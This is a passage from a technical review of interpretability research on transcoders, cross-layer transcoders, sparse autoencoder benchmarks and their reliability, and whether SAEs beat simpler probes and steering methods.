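Several consecutive layers often strengthen the same concept, and a separate transcoder for each layer then needs a new latent for it every time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a study from Anthropic, use cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) to avoid this repetition. A CLT latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's feed-forward block and of every later one, with a separate decoder direction for each. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers plus a penalty

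λ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖dᵢ‖ aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the latent's activation, ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of the vector formed by joining all its decoder directions end to end, and c is a constant. The function tanh rises almost in a straight line at first, then levels off at 1.

The largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents and an L0 of 88, and left about 11.5% of the output unreconstructed. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million latents and an L0 of 235, and left 21.7% unreconstructed.

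Ameisen and colleagues then replaced every feed-forward block in the 18-layer model with the CLT at once. The most likely next token stayed the same for 50% of prompts. Separate transcoders for each layer did worse. This is a hard test, because errors accumulate from layer to layer and the sample included only tokens the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

### Error nodes in attribution graphs

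A replacement that changes half of these predictions can't explain the original model's answers directly. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore calculate the CLT's error at every layer, add it back as a constant, and hold the attention patterns fixed. The corrected replacement gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and the researchers use it to draw an attribution graph showing which latents influence which.

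In the graph, each correction appears as an error node. It influences latents and the output, but nothing leads into it, so a researcher who traces an answer back to one can go no further. Two scores measure how much this affects the graph. The completeness score is the share of influence on important nodes that comes from latents or input tokens instead of error nodes. The replacement score is stricter, counting only influence that researchers can trace all the way from the input tokens to the output.

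In representative graphs, with 10 million latents in each case, the scores were:

| | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoders for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, so the difference in replacement scores probably comes from the number of steps. In another example, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders. If errors supply 20% of the influence at each of 2.3 steps, about 60% remains traceable, compared with about 40% if they supply 22% at each of 3.7 steps. A CLT loses less to error nodes partly because its explanations are shorter.

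On unusual inputs, error nodes can hide the computation of interest. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph did not show what had triggered the refusal. Other graphs fail because the method holds attention patterns fixed. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model copied the letter B but not how it had recognised 1945 as the right year.

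### Which faults have researchers measured in transcoders?

Splitting clearly persists. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Latents also seemed to become less general as the CLT grew. The researchers group related latents by hand to make graphs readable. They also list absorption among their method's limitations and suggest that a hierarchical design such as the Matryoshka SAE might help.

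Paulo and colleagues measured absorption with SAEBench's first-letter test. Averaged over the layers they tested, their scores are as follows, with lower scores meaning less absorption:

| Model | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (6 layers) | 32 | 49 | 41 |
| Llama 3.2 1B (8 layers) | 45 | not tested | 46 |
| Gemma 2 2B (4 layers) | 30 | not tested | 31 |

The scores for single layers vary widely, and skip transcoders had less absorption than SAEs in only 7 of 18 comparisons. Paulo and colleagues list less absorption among their contributions, but later conclude that transcoders can have just as much as SAEs because they "merely change the objective".

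The sparsity incentive should carry over to transcoders, although none of these studies tests this directly. Suppose a block writes p on every word beginning with S and also writes c on "short". On "short", a single latent that writes p + c predicts the block's output as well as two latents that write p and c separately, and it uses one fewer active latent. The first-letter test may also be a poor fit for transcoders, which model only what the block adds. If the block does nothing with first letters, training gives a transcoder no incentive to learn a latent for them.

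The evidence on dead latents is indirect. Paulo and colleagues did not count them, but did plot how often latents fire. Transcoders had fewer very frequent latents and more rare ones than SAEs, though Paulo and colleagues considered the distributions similar overall. A large average activation should also be a problem for transcoders, because the problem depends only on the encoder's input. Mirrored initialisation makes less sense for a transcoder, whose encoder and decoder work with different vectors. Paulo and colleagues start the decoder at zero instead. This could help in a similar way, because a latent's decoder direction first moves towards the error on the inputs where the latent fires.

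Whether a transcoder shrinks its activations should depend on its penalty, as in an SAE. Dunefsky and colleagues use an L1 penalty, which should cause shrinkage, while the TopK transcoders of Paulo and colleagues have no penalty. Anthropic's tanh penalty should fall between the two. With λ = 0.4 and c = 1, a latent that should contribute 0.3 would contribute about 0.1 under either tanh or L1. A latent that should contribute 1 would contribute 0.90 under tanh and 0.8 under L1, and one that should contribute 3 would lose almost nothing under tanh.

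Researchers have measured unexplained error more than any other fault, and it remains substantial. On Pythia-160M, plain transcoders explained between 1.6 and 3.2 percentage points less variance than SAEs in five of six layers and tied in the first. Only transcoders with a linear path explained more variance than SAEs. None of these studies separates the error into linear and nonlinear parts, so it is unknown whether transcoders have the same kind of error as SAEs.

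### Transcoders in Gemma Scope 2

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's second public collection, includes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. The transcoders come with and without a linear path. CLTs require much more compute, because the number of decoder weights grows with the square of the number of layers, and the collection includes them only for the two smallest models.

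The linear path reduced the unexplained variance at a given L0 for both transcoders and CLTs. It also made attribution graphs more compact. On a prompt where the model must finish an acronym, fewer latents accounted for the same share of the influence on the answer. CLTs needed fewer latents than separate transcoders, as Anthropic had found, but the published comparison covers only this prompt.

McDougall and colleagues report the firing frequency and interpretability of latents only for residual-stream SAEs, where an extra penalty eliminated latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. They do not report tests of splitting or absorption in transcoders, and they list a better understanding of splitting as an open problem.

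The collection uses the two methods for different purposes. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* web page, Matryoshka training helps SAEs find more useful concepts and "resolve flaws", while transcoders make multi-step computations easier to follow.

### Do transcoders reproduce the layer's own computation?

A transcoder can predict a block's output correctly and still calculate it differently from the block. To test this, researchers need a model whose true components they know. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward block to be active at a time. Each neuron writes a fixed direction, so the block's output is a sum of at most eight known directions. The neurons were much easier to interpret than those in an ordinary model with the same prediction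 loss.

The researchers trained a transcoder and an SAE on one block, both with 8,192 latents and k = 8. For each neuron's direction, they found the most similar latent:

| | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity to the true directions | 0.465 | 0.709 |
| Share of variance unexplained | 3.8% | 1.0% |

The SAE explained over 96% of the variance with mostly wrong directions, even though the right ones fit its design exactly. The transcoder did better but was far from perfect, since a cosine similarity of 0.709 means an angle of about 45 degrees.

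One objection is that the transcoder had nearly the same structure as the block, which makes the block easier to copy. Korznikov and colleagues changed k to 4 and 16 and tried BatchTopK and Matryoshka versions, and the transcoder still did better every time. But all these versions take linear readings and then apply a cutoff. An ordinary feed-forward block has many neurons active at once, so the transcoder's advantage may be smaller there.

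Ameisen and colleagues tested their CLTs by changing latents' activations in ordinary models and checking whether the effects matched the replacement's predictions. One layer later, the predicted and actual effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger CLTs were slightly worse at predicting the direction of the effects, despite their better reconstructions.

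Sparsity penalties also favor CLTs that skip steps. Suppose feature A makes one block write B, and the next block reads B and writes C. A faithful CLT uses one latent for each step, but a single latent that reads A and writes both B and C gives the same outputs. If all activations and directions have length 1, this shortcut lowers the number of active latents from 2 to 1 and the sum of activation times decoder length from 2 to √2, or about 1.41. Anthropic's tanh penalty falls by at least the same proportion as that sum. The saving is the same as in the earlier absorption example, but here it removes a step of the computation instead of a general concept.

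*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 ICML paper, demonstrates this fault in a toy model that computes a logical function. The CLT replaced a circuit of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same answers. Ameisen and colleagues had earlier described a possible case in a real model, where latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other over several layers but the CLT's graph doesn't show this. The ICML paper also gives preliminary evidence from language models that separate transcoders and CLTs sometimes lead to very different explanations of the same behaviour.

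## Can the measured improvements be trusted?

Large measured differences between SAE designs are fairly trustworthy, but most of SAEBench's tests are too noisy to rank similar designs. Two of the tests can give better SAEs worse scores, and both had supported the case for the Matryoshka SAE. That design still has some support, because it also did best in a large test on artificial activations with known features.

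Nobody knows which features a language model uses, so researchers can't check an SAE's latents against the right answers. Instead, they rank designs by proxies, which are scores that should be high if the latents match real features. Noise in a proxy can hide a real difference between two SAEs. A proxy can also be affected by something other than quality, and repeating the test doesn't correct that error.

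David Chanin, one of SAEBench's developers, looked for both problems in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, a May 2026 audit of SAEBench. He examined six tests: automated interpretability, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation, and two versions of sparse probing. The original version uses five datasets, and the one SAEBench added later uses 113.

### Noise in repeated tests

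Chanin first ran each test five times on a single SAE, changing only the random seed, so any variation in the scores was noise. The SAE was a Gemma Scope JumpReLU SAE with about 65,000 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

If a test's scores have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of s√2. Five runs give only a rough estimate of s, so a difference has to exceed 2.78 × s√2, or about 3.93s, to be significant at the usual 95% level. This gives the following thresholds:

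| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.039 |

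In the last three rows, the number of latents is how many the tester sets to zero. For targeted probe perturbation with 10 latents, the usual setting, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the average score. Averaging several runs would lower these thresholds, but they account only for noise in the tests. Retraining the same design from a different random start adds more noise.

### Scores that fall during training

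Next, Chanin trained two BatchTopK SAEs and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens and tested each at regular intervals. Reconstruction, sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's combined score all improved as training went on. The other two tests often got worse. For the two SAEs with k = 50, their scores changed by these amounts per billion tokens:

| Test and design | 10 latents set to zero | 50 latents | 500 latents |
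|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation removal, BatchTopK | −0.065 | −0.077 | −0.038 |
| Spurious correlation removal, Matryoshka | +0.005 | −0.025 | −0.066 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, BatchTopK | +0.010 | −0.048 | −0.030 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, Matryoshka | +0.025 | −0.021 | −0.026 |

Targeted probe perturbation scores fell in all four SAEs when Chanin set 50 or more latents to zero, but rose with 10. Spurious correlation removal scores fell in both BatchTopK SAEs even with 10 latents, the metric's usual setting.

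Chanin assumes that training makes an SAE better, and so treats a score that falls during training as a fault in the test. But training may make an SAE worse in some respects. As an SAE learns to absorb general features into specific ones, it could separate concepts less cleanly, and a good test of disentanglement should then give it a lower score. Settling this requires SAEs whose quality is known.

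### Artificial activations with known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench, which generates artificial activation vectors with 768 dimensions from 16,384 known features. On average, about 34 features are active per input. As in language, a few features are common and most are rare.

About two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees. Each tree has three levels below its root, and each parent has four children. A child can be active only when its parent is, and two children of the same parent are never active together, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird. The benchmark also adds random correlations between features. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, to imitate the shortage of latents in SAEs for language models.

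Two measures compare a trained SAE with the known features:

- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures directions. It pairs each latent with a different feature so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall, then averages their cosine similarities.
- The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, measures firing. It treats each latent as a detector for the feature its direction matches best.

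### Comparing the tests with the known features

For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, covering five designs at seven levels of sparsity. He then built artificial versions of three SAEBench tests and checked whether they ranked the SAEs in the same order as the MCC. A rank correlation of 1 means perfect agreement. RAVEL and automated interpretability need real text, so he couldn't include them.

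| Test | Rank correlation with MCC |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features, 16 latents | +0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features, 16 latents | +0.87 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 latents | −0.03 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 500 latents | +0.60 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | +0.65 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 100 latents | −0.15 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | −0.64 |

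Sparse probing tracked quality reasonably well, but almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, so the scores hardly distinguish good SAEs from one another. Targeted probe perturbation had no relation to quality at its usual setting of 10 latents. It tracked quality better on features too rare to expect the SAEs to learn.

Spurious correlation removal did track SAE quality when the test set 10 latents to zero. But when Chanin constructed a perfect SAE, with the true directions and the true activations, it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This may be because the test sets a fixed number of latents to zero. In a perfect SAE, only one or two latents carry the unwanted concept, so the other eight or nine belong to other concepts, including some that the probe may need.

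The correlation at 10 latents also varied with the artificial data, from +0.90 to −0.10 across three variants of SynthSAEBench, though Chanin trained only five SAEs on each. He recommends that researchers stop using either test.

### What this means for the Matryoshka SAE

Two conclusions about the Matryoshka SAE now have weaker support. Bussmann and colleagues used both tests, alongside absorption and sparse probing, to argue that it separates concepts better than other designs. Karvonen and colleagues found that its main strength in SAEBench was disentanglement.

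The training results suggest one way the Matryoshka SAE could gain an undeserved lead. With k = 50, its advantage over BatchTopK in spurious correlation removal would grow by 0.07 over a billion tokens of training, mainly because the BatchTopK score falls. This growth is more than twice the smallest reliable difference. The lead could still be genuine if BatchTopK SAEs mix concepts more as they train, but this test can't show whether they do.

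Faults in the spurious correlation removal test may also explain why SAEs with higher weights on small prefixes scored better on it in *Feature Hedging*. That result is weak evidence that those weights improve an SAE if the test can score an imperfect SAE above a perfect one.

The audit did not cover the absorption test, so it does not undermine the large drop in absorption on Gemma-2-2B. It also does not resolve the doubts about how SAEBench measures partial absorption.

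### Can the tests separate similar SAEs?

Most new methods make a small change to an existing design, so Chanin also checked whether SAEBench could detect such changes. He trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, which differed only in how many randomly chosen prefixes the loss used at each training step. He trained each variant three times and tested it throughout training. For each of 34 scores, he worked out how much of the variation came from the choice of variant, from differences between training runs, and from fluctuations during a run.

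Only seven scores separated the variants reliably, by which Chanin means that the variant accounted for more than 20% of the variation:

| Score | Share of variation due to the variant |
|---|---|
| Share of latents that are alive | 78% |
| Cosine similarity of the reconstruction | 40% |
| Variance explained | 39% |
| Squared error | 39% |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 1 latent | 27% |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 25% |
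| RAVEL, combined score | 25% |

Three of the seven scores measure reconstruction, which is widely considered an insufficient guide to quality, and one counts live latents. Only the other three measure anything about concepts. Spurious correlation removal with 10 latents reached only 9%. For nine of the 34 scores, a different variant won in each of the three training runs, so a researcher who trained each variant once could have recommended any of those three.

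The four variants might represent concepts about equally well, which would make them hard to tell apart even with an ideal test. But the tests also ranked them inconsistently, with an average correlation between rankings of only 0.08, compared with 0.44 for the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, which differ much more. The 113-dataset version of sparse probing was the most reliable test of concepts overall, which suggests that using more datasets could improve the other tests.

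### Which designs recover known features best?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used SynthSAEBench to compare the designs, with five training runs at each level of sparsity. The Matryoshka SAE had the best MCC and F1 scores even though it reconstructed the activations poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs scored similarly on every measure, with almost identical F1 scores at an L0 of 20 and 25. The differences between repeated runs were mostly too small to see on the charts, so this ranking is much less noisy than SAEBench's.

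The Matryoshka SAE kept its lead in most variations of the data, including those with stronger correlations and deeper trees. When the researchers made the strength of each feature vary much more from input to input, however, the original L1 design matched the true directions best, and they could not explain why.

### Why matching pursuit SAEs were misleading

The best reconstructions came from matching pursuit SAEs, which Costa and co-workers introduced in 2025. These have no separate encoder. Like gradient pursuit, they choose latents one at a time. The remainder r starts as the whole activation vector, and each step subtracts the part along the best-matching direction d:

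r_new = r − (d · r) d

Matching pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time and subtract the part each one explains. After k steps, the subtracted parts add up to the reconstruction. An ordinary encoder computes all its latents in one step, so it can't account for what the other latents have already explained. Choosing latents one at a time should therefore work better, and it did reduce the reconstruction error, but matching pursuit SAEs had poor MCC and F1 scores.

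Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the reason by changing the number of dimensions. With fewer dimensions, the same features overlap more and are harder to tell apart. MCC and F1 fell for the matching pursuit SAEs, as expected, but their variance explained rose because they were using accidental overlaps between features to reduce the error.

If a latent's direction has a cosine similarity of c with the remainder, subtracting the latent's contribution removes a fraction c² of the squared error, whether or not its feature is present. By a rough estimate, the closest match between two unrelated features in 768 dimensions has a similarity of about 0.15, which removes about 2% of the error. In 256 dimensions, the similarity would be about 0.26 and the reduction about 7%. Ten such matches in a row would add ten false activations and remove about 20% of the error in 768 dimensions, or about half in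 256.

Better search is therefore not an obvious way to reduce dark matter, because it can shrink the unexplained error while making the latents less accurate. Chanin had already seen matching pursuit SAEs reconstruct language model activations well but score poorly on SAEBench. He could not have identified the cause this way on language models, because their true features aren't known.

### The gap between SAEs and supervised probes

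No design fully recovered the features. The best F1 score, from a Matryoshka SAE, was about 0.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained supervised probes, one for each of the 4,096 most common features, and their F1 scores averaged 0.974. As with the first-letter latents, raising L0 reduced misses but increased false activations, so no L0 gave a near-perfect score.

The comparison favors the probes in one way and the SAEs in another. Each probe's decision threshold was chosen to maximize its F1 score, whereas a latent counted as firing whenever it was above zero. Better thresholds for the latents might close some of the gap. But two latents may match the same feature, and the SAE's average leaves out features that no latent matches, so a high F1 score doesn't mean that an SAE has found all 4,096 features.

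SAEs fell short on SynthSAEBench even though every feature in it is a single direction. They can therefore fail for reasons other than the one critics sometimes suggest for their failures on language models, which is that real features are not single directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso infer that the bottleneck lies in how SAEs are designed and trained.

The result shows that perfectly linear features in a network would not be enough to make current SAEs succeed. Features with several dimensions may still cause further errors in real models, and even a better design may be unable to match the probes, which learn from labels that an SAE never gets. Because there are four times as many features as latents, training also favors mixing features, as in hedging. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider this part of the problem that new designs should solve.

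### Limits of the artificial data

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge the main limits of SynthSAEBench. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, how much they overlap or how often they form hierarchies, so the benchmark's settings for these are guesses. They estimate that its features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. Real activations may also have properties that nobody has thought to include.

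The hierarchy probably helps the Matryoshka SAE, which was designed for hierarchical features. All of the 4,096 most common features belong to trees. The top three levels of the trees contain 128, 512 and 2,048 features, and the Matryoshka SAEs in the test had prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents. A researcher working on a language model couldn't match the prefixes to the hierarchy this closely. The Matryoshka SAE also led on deeper trees with different level sizes, so its advantage doesn't depend on an exact match, but those trees still had 128 roots.

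Artificial data without any hierarchy gave a different ranking. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 independent features, about 20 of them active at a time. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so a shortage of latents could not cause errors. They counted how many features had a close match among the latents:

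| | TopK | BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| All features equally common | 99.9% | almost none |
| Some features much more common | 43% | 7% to 9% |

In the second case, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, so reconstruction did not show that TopK had found several times as many features as the others. Nearly all the features the SAEs found were among the most common. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because its strict limit on every input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

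SynthSAEBench's comparison leaves out the plain TopK design, so the two studies don't contradict each other about it. They differ on the Matryoshka SAE, which had no clear advantage in this experiment. The features here are also more similar to each other. A typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.36 with its closest neighbour, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. The best design for recovering features therefore depends on assumptions about the data that nobody can yet check against a language model.

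### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues also asked whether tests on real activations can distinguish a trained SAE from one that has learned much less. They trained three restricted versions on activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In the first, the decoder directions were fixed at random. In the second, the encoder weights were fixed at random. In the third, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

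The SAEs with limited movement scored almost as well as fully trained ones:

| Test | Fully trained | Limited movement |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| RAVEL | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The researchers conclude that good scores on these tests are not enough to show that features are meaningful. They describe this as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment of SAEs.

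But an SAE can still learn a great deal when its directions can move only a limited distance from their random start. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its start can have a similarity of up to 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that start, whereas a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has a similarity of about 0.02 with any given feature. The encoder was also trained without this limit, so a latent could fire on exactly the right inputs.

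Keeping the decoder or encoder completely fixed made a larger difference in some tests. For JumpReLU SAEs, variance explained fell to 0.58 with a fixed decoder and 0.60 with a fixed encoder. RAVEL scores for BatchTopK fell to about 0.6. Sparse probing scores hardly changed with a fixed decoder. At an L0 of 225, the score was 0.70, the same as for the fully trained SAE.

Chanin's audit explains that last result. He took a trained SAE and shuffled its decoder directions, so that every latent kept its activations but wrote the wrong direction. Sparse probing and automated interpretability gave the same scores as before, because they look only at when latents fire. RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29. He also tested an SAE with entirely random weights and the same L0 as the trained one:

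| Test | Trained SAE | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets | 0.858 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 |

Every test, including spurious correlation removal, showed that something was wrong with the random SAE. But a researcher who saw only its first two scores might mistake it for a weak but working SAE.

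### SAEs trained on random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so an SAE trained on it can't find learned concepts. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomized weights. As a control, they replaced a trained model's usual token vectors with random noise, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

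In an automated interpretability test, a language model judged whether highlighted words fitted the descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the control were close to chance.

The control suggests an explanation. A random network still turns each word into a consistent vector. If an input x is a sparse sum of directions dᵢ with strengths zᵢ, multiplying it by any matrix W gives

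Wx = Σᵢ zᵢ (W dᵢ)

which is a sparse sum with the same strengths and new directions. An SAE can therefore recover structure that was already in the text, such as which word is present. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks may even make their inputs look sparser, but they did not establish which effect matters more in the Pythia models.

The latents themselves did differ. Those in the random networks tended to fire on one word or a few in both early and late layers, while those in the trained networks fired on a wider range of words in later layers, as would be expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. A latent that fires only on one word is easy to describe, so it can get a high interpretability score even if it shows nothing about what the network has learned.

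Some results do show a difference between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues found earlier that interpretability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues also saw lower scores for random versions of the smallest Pythia model, though the gap narrowed as the models grew. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, SAEs found far more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that useful chess concepts, unlike words, are not necessarily rare in the data, so a random network wouldn't pass them on in sparse form.

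Heap and colleagues limit their claim to interpretability scores. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones, and they replaced an earlier title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, with one that refers only to the scores. They tested only TopK SAEs, so their results don't show that one design is better than another. But the results do weaken any ranking based only on average interpretability scores, including Paulo and colleagues' ranking of transcoders above SAEs. To support such a ranking, researchers would also need to count how many latents respond only to single words, as Dunefsky and colleagues did.

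## Did fixing the faults make sparse autoencoders more useful?

There is little evidence so far that it did. In three studies from 2025, SAEs did worse than simpler methods at detecting concepts in a language model's activations or at steering what the model writes. Most of the SAEs in these studies were JumpReLU or TopK designs, which should not shrink their activations but are still prone to absorption. One of the studies also compared eight designs, including the Matryoshka SAE, and found no significant improvement from older to newer ones. SAEs have a better record at finding concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

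### Probing under difficult conditions

SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with one another, but a researcher who wants to detect a concept can also train a probe directly on the model's activations. An SAE computes its latents from those same activations, so the latents contain no extra information, but they could still make the concept easier to learn. If a few latents already represent the concept, a probe trained only on those latents is less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. This should help most when good training data is scarce.

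Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball or whether a headline ran on the front page. They used Gemma-2-9B with JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope, and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B with TopK SAEs from Llama Scope. For each task, they selected 16 or 128 latents as in SAEBench's sparse probing test and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this with logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, decision trees and small neural networks, all applied directly to the activations.

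The score was the AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The researchers imagined someone who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and uses it on new data. SAE probes are worth having if adding them to the available methods raises this person's score on the new data.

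With plenty of balanced training data, the SAE probe scored highest on the validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding it slightly lowered the average score on new data. The researchers then tested three harder conditions: as few as two training examples, one class much rarer than the other, and up to half of the training examples mislabeled. SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement in any of them.

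They also often did worse than logistic regression on eight tasks where the new data differed in kind from the training data. In one task, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. One would expect feature splitting to produce a separate latent for the English phrase, but the experiment didn't establish the cause.

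Kantamneni and colleagues also re-examined an earlier, more favourable result from Anthropic, where SAE probes had slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a single dataset. Anthropic's probes used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, not just on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, the share of tasks that SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes were still reading only the last token. When the researchers added ordinary probes that learn which tokens to attend to, the SAE share fell to 8.7%. They write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the project, that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing when they looked hard for a strong alternative.

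One objection is that the main experiments all used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where the ordinary probes did best. Some concepts may be easier to capture with a few latents in another layer.

### Detection and steering in AxBench

Steering means changing a model's activations so that its answers include a chosen concept. With an SAE, one can add a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to the activations as the model generates text. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this with other steering methods and also tested how well each method detects concepts.

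They used two layers from each of the instruction-following versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from automatically written descriptions of the SAE's latents, so every concept came with a latent that supposedly represented it. For the methods that need labelled data, another language model wrote 144 training examples per concept.

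To score steering, a language model judged whether each answer contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. It gave 0, 1 or 2 for each, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. The averages over the four layers were:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
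| ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. This simple calculation was better than the SAE at both detection and steering. ReFT-r1 also learns a single direction per concept, but trains it for both tasks together.

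The last two rows suggest that wrong or shallow descriptions caused much of the SAE's failure at detection. When Wu and colleagues ignored the descriptions and chose the latent that best separated the training examples, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, about the same as counting words. Steering did not improve. The linear probe's score also shows that a method can detect a concept well without steering well.

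### Can better labels rescue steering?

In a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) put more of the blame on the descriptions. They labelled latents with the topic tags that users attach to their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each pair of latent and tag, they measured how well they could predict the tag from the share of a post's tokens on which the latent fired. They dropped rare tags and any latents with little estimated effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best pairs for each site.

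The SAEs again came from Gemma Scope. With the new labels, steering at several of the sites scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but below prompting. A random sample of latents with their original descriptions scored about as poorly as before. Low-L0 SAEs steered no better than high-L0 ones.

These results show that some latents steer well, but the comparison with LoRA is uneven. LoRA was scored on *AxBench*'s concepts, while the new test used simple topics such as baseball. Prompting scored higher on the new topics than on *AxBench*'s concepts, so LoRA might have too. The selection also favours SAEs, because it starts from the latents that match a tag well. Someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept needs a good latent for it, and the 50 best pairs don't show how often one exists.

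Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend steering with SAEs in products, because it damages the model in a controlled way. They see steering mainly as a way to check a latent's label. If raising a latent makes the model write about baseball, the label "baseball" is probably right.

### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team describe training probes for a task with a direct use in safety, recognising users' harmful requests. Some of the requests included a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around the model's refusals. They trained the probes on some datasets and jailbreaks and tested them on others. They expected SAE probes to have an advantage on the unfamiliar examples, because a probe that uses a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up misleading patterns than one that uses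 thousands of raw numbers.

Linear probes generalized better to unfamiliar kinds of examples than probes on sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents did. On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, linear probes had an AUC above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar examples. Probes on a single JumpReLU latent did much worse. Probes on five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of examples but did worse on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap between the SAE probes and the linear probes.

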